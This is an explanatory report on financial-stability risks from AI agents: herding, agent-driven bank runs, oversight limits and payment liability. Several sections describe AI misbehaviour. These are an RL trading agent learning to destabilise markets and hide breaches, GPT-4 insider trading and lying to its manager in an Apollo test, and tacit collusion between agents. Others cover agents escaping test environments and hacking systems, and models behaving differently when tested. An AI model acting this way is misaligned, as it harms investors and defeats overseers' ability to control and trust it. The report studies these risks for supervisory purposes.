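People can profit in a falling market by buying while others sell, which helps to stop the fall. Language models may be slower to do this. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment by Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues in which players earned more by making different choices from each other. The people diversified, but the language models remained about as similar as before. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* itself simulates a freight market in which the agents agreed strongly at first. How long this lasted depended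 on the market's institutions, because prices and capacity changed in response to the agents' choices. Prices in financial markets also respond to traders' choices, so strong agreement on the first day of a crisis might not last.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to assume that AI agents will cause crashes, but the risk remains. Variety among agents reduces herding when it affects what makes them sell, and accurate information helps to correct prices. A market where most agents have similar loss limits and read the same news would have neither protection if the news were wrong.

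### Project Logos

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, launched a project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on 4 June 2026 to develop a more direct test. The London and Eurosystem centres of the BIS Innovation Hub, which develops technology for central banks, are running it.

BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated financial market in which language models act as portfolio managers, choosing how to divide money between investments. Researchers will compare the models under controlled conditions with managers that follow fixed rules, such as always keeping 60% of the portfolio in shares. If share prices fell, a manager following that rule would buy more shares to get back to 60%, and anyone who knew the rule could predict the purchase. A language model might buy, sell or wait, depending on how it interpreted the news.

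The researchers want to see how the language models interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time, and which conditions make the managers' decisions more or less alike. Breeden described the purpose as learning "which aspects of agent design could drive herding behaviour". The BIS's poster for the project, *Project Logos*, adds plans to examine how agents amplify market moves under stress and uncertainty, and to test ways of changing the agents' behaviour. The launch material does not specify which models the researchers will use, which shocks they will simulate, or which settings they will vary between runs.

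The comparison with rule-based managers should help to separate the effects of AI from those of automation in general. If both groups sold heavily after the same shock, the cause might be the limits on their portfolios rather than the language models. The project would be most useful to the committee if it also measured the correlation among the agents' trades (r in the illustrations) and the extra selling that follows each price fall (k).

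The planned outputs are a working prototype and a report on how the agents behave. BIS lists the project as ongoing and has not published any results.

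## How customers' agents could speed up withdrawals

Agents can put pressure on a bank just by moving their owners' savings. The committee warned in the Bank of England's November record that agents responding in similar ways "could accelerate deposit movements or investment reallocations". This could make it harder for firms to find enough cash and "reduce the time available for firms and authorities to respond". The committee did not estimate how much money might move or how fast.

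Barr, the Federal Reserve governor, had been blunter three days earlier. EconoTimes reported him as saying that agents might detect a difference in interest rates, or signs of strain at a bank, and move deposits automatically. He warned that agents could shorten a bank run to minutes, according to now Finance's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026).

### Why banks need customers who stay put

A bank lends much of its customers' money for years, mostly as mortgages and business loans, but lets customers empty their current accounts whenever they like. This works because few customers empty their accounts at the same time. Many don't move their money even when they would clearly gain. The FCA's *Mills Review* found £300 billion in low-interest accounts and listed low switching among the market's long-standing weaknesses.

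The customer in the earlier example has £20,000 in a current account. If the account pays nothing and another bank pays 3%, moving the money would earn £600 a year, but the customer may put it off for years. An agent with standing permission could move the money the same afternoon, and the customer's bank would lose cheap funding it had expected to keep.

According to the *Mills Review*, if enough people delegated in this way, money could move continuously as each agent looked for the best deal for its owner. This could "in theory" change the pricing of savings products.

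### Chasing a better rate is not a run

This kind of movement would mainly raise banks' costs. Each extra percentage point of interest on £300 billion would mean banks paying savers another £3 billion a year, and they might charge borrowers more to make up for it. But money that leaves one bank for a better rate usually goes to another bank, and the bank that lost it can offer a higher rate to win it back.

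In a run, customers leave because they fear they won't get their money back, so a higher interest rate may not persuade them to stay. It could even alarm them, since a bank that suddenly pays far more than its rivals may be desperate for cash.

Speed also matters much more in a run than when moving money for a better rate. For the customer with £20,000, waiting a day to get the 3% rate costs about £1.64. Waiting a day to leave a failing bank could put at risk any money above the customer's deposit insurance limit. An agent told to avoid losses therefore has good reason to withdraw before other customers do.

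A slow outflow can still turn into a run. A bank that keeps losing deposits may have to sell investments at a loss, and news of the loss may frighten the remaining customers. Koont, Santos and Zingales studied slow outflows at US banks in *Destabilizing Digital "Bank Walks"*. When the Federal Reserve raised interest rates, banks with digital platforms lost deposits faster than other banks, and their funding costs rose more. Their customers still had to decide to move their money and make the transfers themselves.

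### The liquidity coverage ratio

The main rule that prepares banks for sudden withdrawals is the liquidity coverage ratio:

liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows over 30 days of stress

In normal times the ratio must be at least 100%. Mondaq's *PRA consultation proposes modernising liquidity policy* explains that this means a bank needs enough liquid assets to meet its payments through a 30-day period of stress. These assets are mostly central bank deposits and government bonds, which a bank can quickly turn into cash.

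The rule assumes a withdrawal rate for each type of deposit. The UK text, *Liquidity Outflows and Inflows* (2020), sets the rate at 5% for insured retail deposits if the customer uses the account for everyday transactions or has an established relationship with the bank that makes withdrawal "highly unlikely". The standard rate for other retail deposits is 10%, but the rate can reach 20% for deposits that combine riskier features, such as a very large balance and online-only access.

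These rules are now in the *Liquidity Coverage Ratio (CRR)* part of the PRA's rulebook. The PRA proposed changes to its liquidity rules in March 2026, but not to the ratio. Deloitte's *The PRA's proposal for modernising the liquidity framework* explains that the PRA was concerned about what measures such as higher outflow rates would cost banks and the wider economy.

The assumed 5% rate is the same whether or not an agent runs the account, although an agent could undermine the reasons for it. Long-standing customers tend to stay because they are loyal, busy or forgetful, but their agents need not be. Even a salary account might become less stable, because an agent could leave enough for the week's bills and move the rest elsewhere.

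In an example with invented numbers, a bank has £100 billion of retail deposits, all at the 5% rate, so it prepares to lose £5 billion over 30 days. Agents manage 30% of the balances, or £30 billion. After bad news, they withdraw half of that in a day, so the bank loses £15 billion, three times what it had prepared to lose in 30 days. The table shows how the result changes with the share of balances that agents manage.

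| Share of balances run by agents | Loss in one day if half of that leaves | Compared with the £5 billion assumed over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | £0.5 billion | One-tenth |
| 10% | £5 billion | The same |
| 30% | £15 billion | Three times as much |

Banks usually hold more liquid assets than the minimum. If this bank had a ratio of 150%, it would hold £7.5 billion against these deposits, which is half of what it would need. It could also use liquid assets that it holds against other outflows, such as withdrawals by companies, but companies might be withdrawing their money at the same time.

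The assumption that customers' agents would move half of their balances is the least certain, because nobody has yet seen how these agents behave in a run. If they moved a tenth instead, the bank in the last row would lose £3 billion, which it could easily pay.

### How fast money left Silicon Valley Bank

The best precedent for fast withdrawals is the run on Silicon Valley Bank, a US lender that served technology companies and their investors. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. According to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure, customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March. The bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, but regulators closed it that morning.

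Together, these sums were about 85% of the bank's deposits. Most of this money never left, although reports of the failure often say it all went out in two days. RegTech Analyst's *UK banks face new stress tests under PRA liquidity plan* (2026) more carefully reports that the bank "would have seen" an outflow of 85%.

In *Modernising the liquidity framework for banks and building societies*, a speech published by the Bank of England, Evans compared the run on Silicon Valley Bank with the 2007 run on Northern Rock, a British lender. Northern Rock lost 20% of its deposits in four days, while Silicon Valley Bank lost about a quarter on the first day, roughly five times Northern Rock's daily average. Evans attributed the greater speed of modern runs to round-the-clock digital banking, transfers by phone and social media.

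Silicon Valley Bank's customers were unusual, though. About 94% of its deposits were above the insured limit, and many customers were companies that shared investors and heard the same warnings. They were a little like agents that run on the same model and read the same news, but they had far more to lose than a typical household.

Research on the wider turmoil also suggests the lesson may not fully apply to households. In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner used payments data to identify 22 US banks that suffered runs in March 2023. Large depositors drove the runs, not small ones. An agent could watch a household's bank as closely as a company's finance department watches its own, but most households would still have less reason to withdraw their money.

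US regulators had not applied the full liquidity coverage ratio to Silicon Valley Bank, so its failure did not test the rule. Credit Suisse had to meet such a rule and reported more liquid assets than the rule required. It still lost 25% of its deposits over seven days, according to RegTech Analyst. TLT's *Modernising the Liquidity Policy Framework* reports that the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, found that the outflows of 2023 were far larger and faster than assumed in the ratio.

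The PRA proposed in March 2026 that banks should run their own stress tests of rapid outflows over a week, according to London South East. This would address one weakness of a 30-day measure: a bank can have enough liquid assets for the month but be unable to turn them into cash in the first few days. In the consultation paper, published by the Bank of England, the PRA said it was "unclear" how new technology for accessing deposits might affect outflow rates.

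### Funds that offer daily withdrawals

Many investment funds let investors withdraw money on any working day, even though the funds may own corporate bonds or buildings that take much longer to sell. Suppose a £1 billion fund keeps £50 million in cash, and agents ask for £100 million back on the same morning. The fund has to find another £50 million quickly, perhaps by selling assets at a poor price. If it pays the departing investors a price set before those sales, the remaining investors bear the loss, so an agent that takes this into account will try to withdraw early.

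Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, said in November that withdrawals and forced sales could add to market pressure if funds have borrowed heavily or concentrated their investments, EconoTimes reported. He was discussing funds that own AI-related investments, but fast withdrawals by customers' agents could have the same effect.

Funds have some protections that banks lack. They don't promise to return a fixed sum, so they can adjust the price so that departing investors pay the cost of selling assets. They can also suspend withdrawals, as several UK property funds did after the 2016 Brexit referendum. A suspension gives a fund time to sell, but it might lead agents to pull money out of similar funds before those suspend withdrawals too.

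### What would slow a run

Deposit insurance removes much of the reason to join a bank run. Since December 2025 the UK's Financial Services Compensation Scheme has covered up to £120,000 per person at each authorised bank, up from £85,000. When Northern Rock's customers queued to withdraw their savings in 2007, the scheme covered all of the first £2,000 and 90% of the next £33,000.

Agents could make deposits safer, for example by spreading £300,000 across three banks so that all of it is within the deposit insurance limit. But an agent told to avoid any bank in trouble might still move an insured balance. Its owner might want this, because the insurance scheme aims to pay within seven working days and some people need their money sooner.

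Payment limits would slow some withdrawals. The UK's Faster Payments system allows instant transfers of up to £1 million, but banks set their own lower limits. With a limit of £25,000 a day, a customer would need four days to move £100,000. The same limit would not slow a customer with £20,000, so it would mainly slow withdrawals of the larger balances that insurance may not fully cover.

The Bank of England can also lend to a solvent bank that is short of cash. If it lent £75 against every £100 of mortgages, the bank in the illustration could raise the £15 billion by pledging £20 billion of them. This would be quick only if the bank had already arranged for the Bank of England to assess the loans. The PRA warned in its consultation paper that practical obstacles can seriously delay such borrowing when speed is essential. Silicon Valley Bank faced such obstacles in 2023. The Federal Reserve's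 review found that the bank had not tested its ability to borrow from the central bank in 2022, and could not move enough assets into place in time.

Credit unions cannot use this protection. The BSA (2026), the trade body for building societies, pointed out in its consultation response that they have no access to the Bank of England's lending facilities, even though they also fund long-term mortgages with short-term deposits.

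For now, the strongest reason to doubt that agents will cause a run is that few customers let them move money. The *Mills Review* found that one in five UK adults were open to AI making decisions for them, but that doesn't mean they would give it control of their bank accounts. Some banks also block outside agents. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reported that technical hurdles and customers' inertia are obstacles to agents moving everyone's deposits any time soon.

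Inertia may continue to protect banks even after agents are able to move deposits, because an agent can overcome a customer's reluctance to switch only once the customer has set it up. People who never compare savings rates may be among the last to do so. But the danger to a bank depends on the share of its balances that agents control, not the share of its customers who use them. If wealthier savers adopted agents first, 5% of customers might hold the 30% of balances in the illustration.

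## How agents can slip out of human control

Customers and firms can control an AI agent in three main ways. They can keep a human in the loop to approve each action. They can let the agent act while someone watches and steps in if necessary, which engineers often call having a human *on* the loop. Or they can set limits beforehand, such as the largest payment the agent may make, and let it act unsupervised within them.

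A company could use three kinds of control over an agent that pays its suppliers. With approval, a clerk checks every invoice and presses a button before the agent pays it. If the clerk only watches the payments go out, a wrong one will have left before anyone notices, and the clerk can stop only later ones. Preset limits work at any speed because software can apply them. For example, the agent might be allowed to pay only the suppliers on a list, and no more than £50,000 a day. But the limits cover only what somebody foresaw. If a fraudster gets onto the list, the agent can pay them up to £50,000 a day without breaking any rule.

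### Why a person cannot approve everything

The staff a firm needs to approve every action depends on a simple sum:

reviewers needed = actions per day × time per check ÷ checking time per reviewer per day

The table uses invented numbers and assumes that each reviewer can do six hours of checking a day.

| Agent's actions per day | Time per check | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 payments | 2 minutes | 6 |
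| 20,000 payments | 2 minutes | 112 |
| 20,000 payments | 10 seconds | 10 |
| 306,000 share orders | 10 seconds | 142 |

A firm that makes 20,000 payments a day could review them all with ten people if each check took ten seconds, but each reviewer would then approve 2,000 payments a day. In ten seconds, a reviewer can see that a supplier's name looks familiar but can hardly find out whether the firm ordered the goods.

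The last row is for an agent that sends ten orders a second throughout the London Stock Exchange's eight-and-a-half-hour trading day. Hiring all 142 people would let the firm keep up with the volume, but every order would still wait at least ten seconds, and the price might have moved by then.

Checking a sample of payments costs less than checking them all. Suppose 20 of the 20,000 payments are wrong each day and the firm checks 1% of the total at random. On average it finds one wrong payment every five days, by which time the agent has made about 100. The firm could instead check only the largest payments, which makes sense if those are also the most dangerous, but it would miss a fault that sends £40 to the wrong place 10,000 times.

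Breeden said that a human in the loop for all agent actions was unlikely to be realistic, but she gave no such figures. She concluded that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed", but did not say what these would be. Some in the industry had already told the Bank much the same. In February, Jakubowski (2026) reported in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* that they thought traditional ways of validating and controlling AI were under strain as agents moved into firms' core processes.

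### People approve too readily

Reviewers with plenty of time can still miss mistakes, because people tend to trust a machine that is usually right. Psychologists call this automation bias.

In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the score fell from 82% to 45%. All of them could see the scans, so they had the evidence to reject the wrong suggestions.

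A clerk approving payments might be more suspicious than a doctor, or more bored. But the clerk would also see a long run of correct payments before the first wrong one, and people tend to stop checking after a run like that.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures in February 2026 on how people supervise its coding agent. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Many of them had apparently moved from approving each step to watching the agent work, which is reasonable for software they can correct later but a worse choice for a payment they can't get back.

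### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

Human oversight works only if people can understand a problem and stop it before it does much harm. Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, failed to do this on 1 August 2012, even though its software was far simpler than an AI agent.

Knight had installed new code for sending customers' orders to the exchanges, but a technician had missed one of the eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using years before, and the new orders triggered it. The function kept sending orders without accounting for those the exchanges had already filled.

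The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that the system had made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. The trades covered 154 stocks and over 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. At that rate, the firm would have lost about $50 million while a supervisor spent five minutes working out what an alarm meant.

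Knight's computers sent staff 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed these as warnings and staff generally did not read them. Once trading went wrong, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused the old function to run on those servers too.

The regulator criticised Knight for lacking automatic controls, such as one that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. Such a control could have acted within seconds. The case therefore supports setting limits in advance rather than relying on people to step in. It is only indirect evidence about AI. The loss also fell mainly on Knight, which investors had to rescue, while the wider financial system kept functioning.

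A fault in an AI agent could be harder to recognise than the one at Knight, where the orders were clearly a mistake. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech at the University of Exeter, the external FPC member Jonathan Hall (2024) recalled an experiment in which researchers altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and an image-recognition program then identified the animal as a gibbon with great confidence. Hall asked whether a tiny change in market prices might switch a trading program just as abruptly from buying to heavy selling. A supervisor would find it extremely difficult to tell whether the program had made a mistake or had found something important in the prices.

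### An agent rewarded only for profit

The program that wrongly labelled an image as a gibbon failed at the task its developers had set. Misalignment can arise when software succeeds at its task but the task leaves out something people care about.

Developers can train a trading agent by reinforcement learning. The software tries different actions, receives a score for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. Suppose the score is the day's profit. The agent makes £10,000 on a calm day and £200,000 on a turbulent one, when other traders are desperate to buy or sell. If 2% of days are turbulent, it makes £13,800 a day on average.

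During training, the agent tries selling whenever the market is already weak. This costs £2,000 a day but makes prices less stable, so that 5% of days become turbulent. The average profit rises to £17,500, which raises the agent's score, so it keeps selling. The score doesn't include other investors' losses on the turbulent days, and the agent can cause those losses without wanting to harm anyone.

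The firm's managers might be slow to object, since profit has risen by more than a quarter. On most days they would see only a small extra cost. Hall made this point about an imagined agent called "Flo", which profits by predicting other traders' behaviour rather than by valuing assets. Flo might learn that instability offers the largest profits, and its behaviour might stay hidden until a shock hit the market.

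The committee adopted the argument in its April 2025 paper on AI, which warned that models might learn that stress events "increase their opportunity to make profit" and act to make such events more likely, according to the newspaper report in News Sniffer's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*. The risk is still theoretical. Hall called the speech an extended thought experiment about possible future systems, and an agent would have to hold large positions or trade in a thin market to make prices much less stable by itself.

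Human traders can have the same incentive, as Hall acknowledged, and the rules against market abuse exist partly for that reason. A firm could build those rules into the agent's score by subtracting a penalty for each breach, but it can penalise only the breaches it detects. If a breach earns £8,000 and carries a £50,000 penalty, and the firm detects one in ten, the average penalty is £5,000. The agent's score still rises by an average of £3,000 per breach, and would rise more if the agent hid its breaches better.

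Hall therefore wanted firms to test whether an agent had learned to value compliance itself, "rather than just not getting caught". He was cautiously optimistic about a training method from Anthropic, which teaches a model to judge its own answers against a written set of principles called a constitution. A trading agent's constitution could include the regulator's rule book. Firms would have to repeat the training, because further learning can overwrite what a model learned earlier.

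A language model can break a rule it has been given and hide the breach, even if nobody has trained it to maximise trading profit. In 2023 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, had OpenAI's GPT-4 manage investments for an imaginary firm under pressure to do better. The model received a tip about a coming merger and had been told that its managers disapproved of trading on inside information. It traded on the tip in about three-quarters of the runs, and usually gave its manager a different reason for the trade. The researchers had designed the situation to encourage insider trading and the model is now old, so the rate is no guide to how often a current agent would do this at a bank.

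In June, Breeden compared AI models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching, now Finance reported. In the published text of her speech, she also warned that agents' objectives might drift from their original goals or from those of public policy.

### Why rival agents might collude

Collusion usually means that competitors agree to keep prices high or avoid competing with each other. Agents could end up doing something similar without an agreement, because it is often the most profitable strategy for traders who interact repeatedly.

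Suppose two agents trade the same share. If both hold back, each makes £10 a round. If one trades aggressively while the other holds back, the aggressive one makes £15 that round, but from then on both trade aggressively and each makes only £5 a round. Over ten rounds, each agent makes £100 if both hold back, while one that trades aggressively from the start makes £60 (£15 plus nine rounds at £5). An agent that learns from experience may discover that it should hold back for as long as its rival does.

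Hall argued that agents like Flo would naturally behave in this way, "not because they are immoral" but because the strategy is profitable. Hall also raised two other difficulties for supervisors. Agents may develop signals to each other that people cannot interpret, and one agent's behaviour can change what another learns. A firm could therefore test its agent thoroughly and still find that it behaved differently after some months in a market with other firms' agents.

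At that time Hall saw these as risks from future systems. The Bank was still relaxed more than a year later, in October 2025, when Hall told MPs that it saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, as the reporter Les Commons wrote in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Hall also said that part of the regulators' job was to ask "are we wrong?"

Hall returned to the subject in November 2026, shortly before attending a final policy meeting as a committee member. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity provision. Liquidity provision means standing ready to buy when others want to sell, and to sell when others want to buy. The three dangers are connected because agents that hold back to protect their profits offer worse prices or trade in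 smaller amounts, so a large sale moves the price further.

These warnings came from one member. The committee's November paragraphs on agentic AI cover volatility and pressure on liquidity but do not mention collusion. In April 2025, however, the committee had warned that models could facilitate collusion or other market manipulation without the human manager intending it or knowing about it, according to News Sniffer.

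### What the experiments on collusion found

Hall's 2024 speech drew on research by the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, who built a simulated market to see whether trading algorithms would learn to collude. Their AI traders had private information about an asset's true value, and traded alongside others who bought and sold for reasons unrelated to that value. The researchers called the effect of these other trades noise.

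A trader who knows that a £90 share is really worth £100 can profit by buying it. But heavy buying pushes the price towards £100 and leaves less profit for every trader who knows the share's value. Informed traders would therefore profit most as a group if each bought a little at a time, but each is tempted to buy a lot before the others do.

The AI traders started with no strategy. They learned by reinforcement learning, could not communicate, and had no instruction to cooperate. In some versions of the market they still made almost as much profit as a full cartel would have. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that this happened in two ways, depending on the noise:

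- With little noise, the traders learned to hold back while the price behaved as expected. If it moved in a way that suggested a rival had traded heavily, they traded heavily too, which removed the rival's gain.
- With a lot of noise, they could not tell what rivals had done. But an aggressive trade sometimes lost money through bad luck, and the algorithms then tended to abandon aggressive trading for good. All of them became too cautious, and profits rose because none of them competed hard.

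In the noisy market, the AI traders colluded without punishing each other. The researchers called the first kind of collusion "artificial intelligence" and this second kind "artificial stupidity". Both harmed the rest of the market because prices reflected less of what the AI traders knew and trading became more expensive for other investors.

Studies of shop-style pricing have found similar behaviour. In 2020 Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reported that simple pricing algorithms learned to charge more than competitive prices without communicating. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The algorithms took about 850,000 rounds on average to learn this in the main example, which might seem too slow to matter to a real business.

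Language models can reach prices above the competitive level much faster. In 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for competing firms, and prices rose above that level within a few hundred rounds. The instructions did not mention collusion, and apparently harmless changes to their wording affected how high prices went.

Some evidence also comes from real businesses. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. The researchers inferred which stations used it from changes in how they set prices, so the evidence that the algorithms colluded is strong but circumstantial.

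Collusion is harder in financial markets than in all these settings. Petrol station owners can see a rival's price on a sign, but a fund often cannot tell who made a trade. Many firms trade a popular share, and one aggressive buyer can spoil an arrangement to hold back. The true value of a company also changes constantly, so agents may not face the same situation often enough to learn a stable strategy. Collusion seems more plausible in a market with a few large dealers, such as the market for some corporate bonds, than in the shares of a big company.

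The noisy-market result is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because it does not require agents to identify or punish anyone. It depends on firms using algorithms with similar flaws in how they learn. Hall cited a Dutch regulator's survey that found proprietary trading firms mostly used simpler statistical methods, although most thought reinforcement learning was promising. If firms now rely on language models instead, their agents may not have the same flaw, but they could share others.

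### The incidents behind the committee's warning

The committee cited recent incidents as evidence of misalignment, but the Bank of England's November record does not name them, so any identification is an inference.

The most likely candidates are cases disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic, in which agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Although Reuters reported the disclosures in December, they came before the committee met, because the European Commission had already asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web.

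The Bank's leaders knew about the general problem. In August its governor, Andrew Bailey, warned G20 finance ministers about advanced AI in his role as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries. The OECD's *Bank of England Governor Warns of AI-Driven Financial System Risks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists autonomous agents breaching companies among the cyber risks.

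If these are the right incidents, they are weak evidence about trading or payments but more relevant to preset limits. Such limits might have saved Knight Capital because its faulty software could not have got around them. An agent that can find weaknesses in computer systems might get around a limit, perhaps only because the limit stood between it and its goal. This would explain why the committee asked for robust access controls as well as monitoring. A payments agent that has no password for the securities system has to do much more to cause trouble there than one that is merely instructed to stay out.

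### Are agents easier to check than human traders?

People have also slipped out of their managers' control. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, hid enormous bets behind fictitious trades, and the bank lost €4.9 billion when it unwound them in January 2008. Unlike Kerviel's managers, an agent's managers can record every instruction, every piece of data the agent read and every order it sent. They can also copy the agent and run it through the same situation thousands of times.

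Suppose an agent breaks a rule in one of every 1,000 situations of a certain kind. If its managers run 3,000 independent tests, they have a 95% chance of seeing a breach at least once. They can then change one detail at a time, such as the size of a loss or the wording of an instruction, to find what triggers it. No bank could put a human trader through 3,000 market crashes, and a trader would remember the earlier ones.

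Hall proposed such tests for trading agents, with two additions to banks' usual practice. Developers should search deliberately for the conditions that make an agent behave badly, because a small change in the market may cause a large change in its behaviour. The tests should also look for any hidden tendency to amplify a shock, in addition to checking whether the firm would survive one.

The advantage shrinks if an agent can tell it is being tested. The 95% figure holds only if the agent behaves the same way in the test as in the market, and Breeden cited evidence that some models do not. In that case, 3,000 clean results might only mean that the agent recognised the simulation. Human traders also behave better when observed, but managers don't usually treat good behaviour in an exam as proof of how a trader will behave on the trading floor.

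Records also have limits. A log of orders is reliable evidence of what an agent did, but the agent's written explanation of why may be incomplete or false, as in the GPT-4 experiment. Hall pointed out a related problem, that one simplified explanation of how a model works can fit several models that behave differently in some situations. An agent that sends 306,000 orders a day produces far more records than a person can review, so firms will probably use other software to pick out the suspicious orders, and they will have to test that software too.

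A firm can reduce the problem by using AI only to find patterns in prices, then writing those patterns into a simpler trading program whose behaviour is easier to predict. Hall believed in 2024 that firms were already doing this. The approach gives up some of the speed and flexibility that make agents attractive, but managers can test the simpler program once and expect the results to hold until they change it.

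A bank can't expect an agent to behave as it did in testing if the agent keeps learning or runs on a model the supplier updates. A bank that tested its agent in January and received a new version of the model in March would have to repeat the tests before relying on the results.

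## Who bears the loss when a customer's agent pays wrongly

Banks know which agents they run, but they may not know when a customer's agent, rather than the customer, has made a payment. The traceability that the committee called for in the Bank of England's November record would help banks find out.

UK law has detailed rules for payments that go wrong, but Parliament and the regulators wrote them for people who approve payments themselves. A bank must normally refund a payment that the customer did not authorise. If the customer did authorise it, they usually bear the loss unless they were the victim of a scam or can recover the money from someone else.

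### When has a customer authorised a payment?

Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a customer has authorised a payment only if they consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. They must give consent in a form agreed with the bank, such as entering a PIN or approving the payment in an app. They can withdraw consent to a series at any time, and after that the bank can't treat future payments in the series as authorised.

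An agent with standing permission to pay relies on the customer's consent to a series of payments. People already give this kind of consent when they let a gym collect a monthly fee, but the gym is always the payee and the customer knows roughly what it will charge. An agent may choose the payee, the amount and the goods. The regulations do not specify how much a customer can leave to the agent and still have consented to the payment.

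If a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and had no technical fault. A record that somebody used the customer's card or login is "not in itself necessarily sufficient" to prove that the customer authorised the payment, according to *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*.

The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after it learns of the payment, unless it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud and reports this to the authorities. The customer must report the payment promptly, and no later than 13 months after the money left the account.

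Customers sometimes bear some or all of the loss. *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* let a bank charge a customer up to £35 if someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or other means of payment, unless the customer could not have noticed the problem beforehand. A customer who acted fraudulently bears the whole loss, as does one who was grossly negligent in protecting their card or login. The FCA's guidance describes gross negligence as a very significant degree of carelessness. But for most online purchases, even a grossly negligent customer bears none of the loss.

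These refund rules were current in August 2026. The government has recently changed other parts of the regulations, according to HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), and a bank can now delay a payment for up to 72 hours if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a scam and needs time to contact the customer. This could help when an agent makes the payment, because the bank can ask the customer about a payment that no person has seen.

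The government has also committed to removing the rules on strong customer authentication from the regulations, so that the FCA can write more flexible ones. Strong authentication requires two kinds of proof, such as a password and a registered phone. At present, an honest customer owes nothing if the bank failed to require strong authentication when it should have. The new rules will need to specify when a bank must make this check on an agent's payment, and who bears the loss if it doesn't.

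### The scheme for people tricked into paying

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster persuades someone to send them money. Because the victim authorised the payment, the ordinary refund rules do not cover it. Since 7 October 2024, a separate scheme has required payment firms to reimburse most victims, and the sending and receiving firms each pay half (Payment Expert, *PSR drops APP fraud reimbursement cap to £85,000*, 2024).

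The cap was still £85,000 per claim in June 2026, according to Frontier Economics (2026), the consultancy that evaluated the scheme. The regulator originally proposed £415,000. The sending firm can deduct an excess of up to £100, unless the victim is vulnerable.

The scheme covers bank transfers through Faster Payments and CHAPS, the system for high-value payments, according to *One year on impact of APP reimbursement on victims* by the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR). The scheme excludes card payments and ordinary disputes with honest sellers. The government is merging the PSR into the FCA.

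The PSR reports that firms now reimburse 97% of the money in claims within the scheme, but only 65% across all APP scam claims. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) explains that the other losses are outside the scheme or subject to its limits and exceptions. The PSR planned to consult formally on this inconsistency in December 2026.

### Four ways to lose £600

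Suppose a customer has an AI agent that can shop online, and £600 leaves the customer's account for a laptop. The table gives the likely result under current law in four cases.

| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss | How certain this is |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the instruction and bought the wrong laptop | The customer, unless the seller takes it back | Fairly certain |
| The agent exceeded a £500 spending limit | The bank, if it had agreed to the limit; otherwise probably the customer | Fairly certain if the bank agreed to the limit, uncertain if only the agent had it |
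| A fake shop deceived the agent | For a bank transfer, the customer's bank and the fraudster's bank, half each | Uncertain |
| A thief used the customer's login | The customer's bank, which may recover the money from the shop | Nearly certain for a stolen bank login, less so for a stolen agent login |

### The agent misreads the instruction

The customer asked for a Windows laptop, and the agent bought one that runs different software. The bank's rules are about consent to the payment, and the customer had allowed the agent to make payments of this size, though they might argue that they never consented to this purchase. The bank never saw the shopping instruction and could not have spotted the mistake.

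Sending the laptop back is usually the simplest remedy. Consumers can cancel most online purchases from a business within 14 days of delivery, although they may have to pay for the return. This right doesn't cover some purchases, including hotel bookings. If the agent had booked a £600 room for the wrong weekend, the customer would depend on the hotel's cancellation policy.

The customer could also claim against the company that provides the agent. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires businesses to perform services with reasonable care and skill, but a mistake does not prove that the company was careless. If the agent gets 999 purchases in 1,000 right, a court might decide that the company took reasonable care, and the customer whose purchase went wrong would get nothing. The claim would be weaker if the customer's instruction was vague.

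The FCA's *Mills Review* found that about 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, but few know that formal routes to recourse will not apply. A customer can take a complaint against a bank to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, but may have to go to court over £600 if the complaint is against an unregulated AI company.

### The agent exceeds its spending limit

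If a customer set a £500 limit and the agent paid £600 for a laptop, the result depends on whether the customer set the limit with the bank. The regulations let a bank and its customer agree spending limits on a card or other means of payment. If the bank agreed to the limit but let the payment through, it would struggle to show that the customer had consented. It would then have to refund the full £600, not just the £100 above the limit, though the customer would presumably have to return the laptop.

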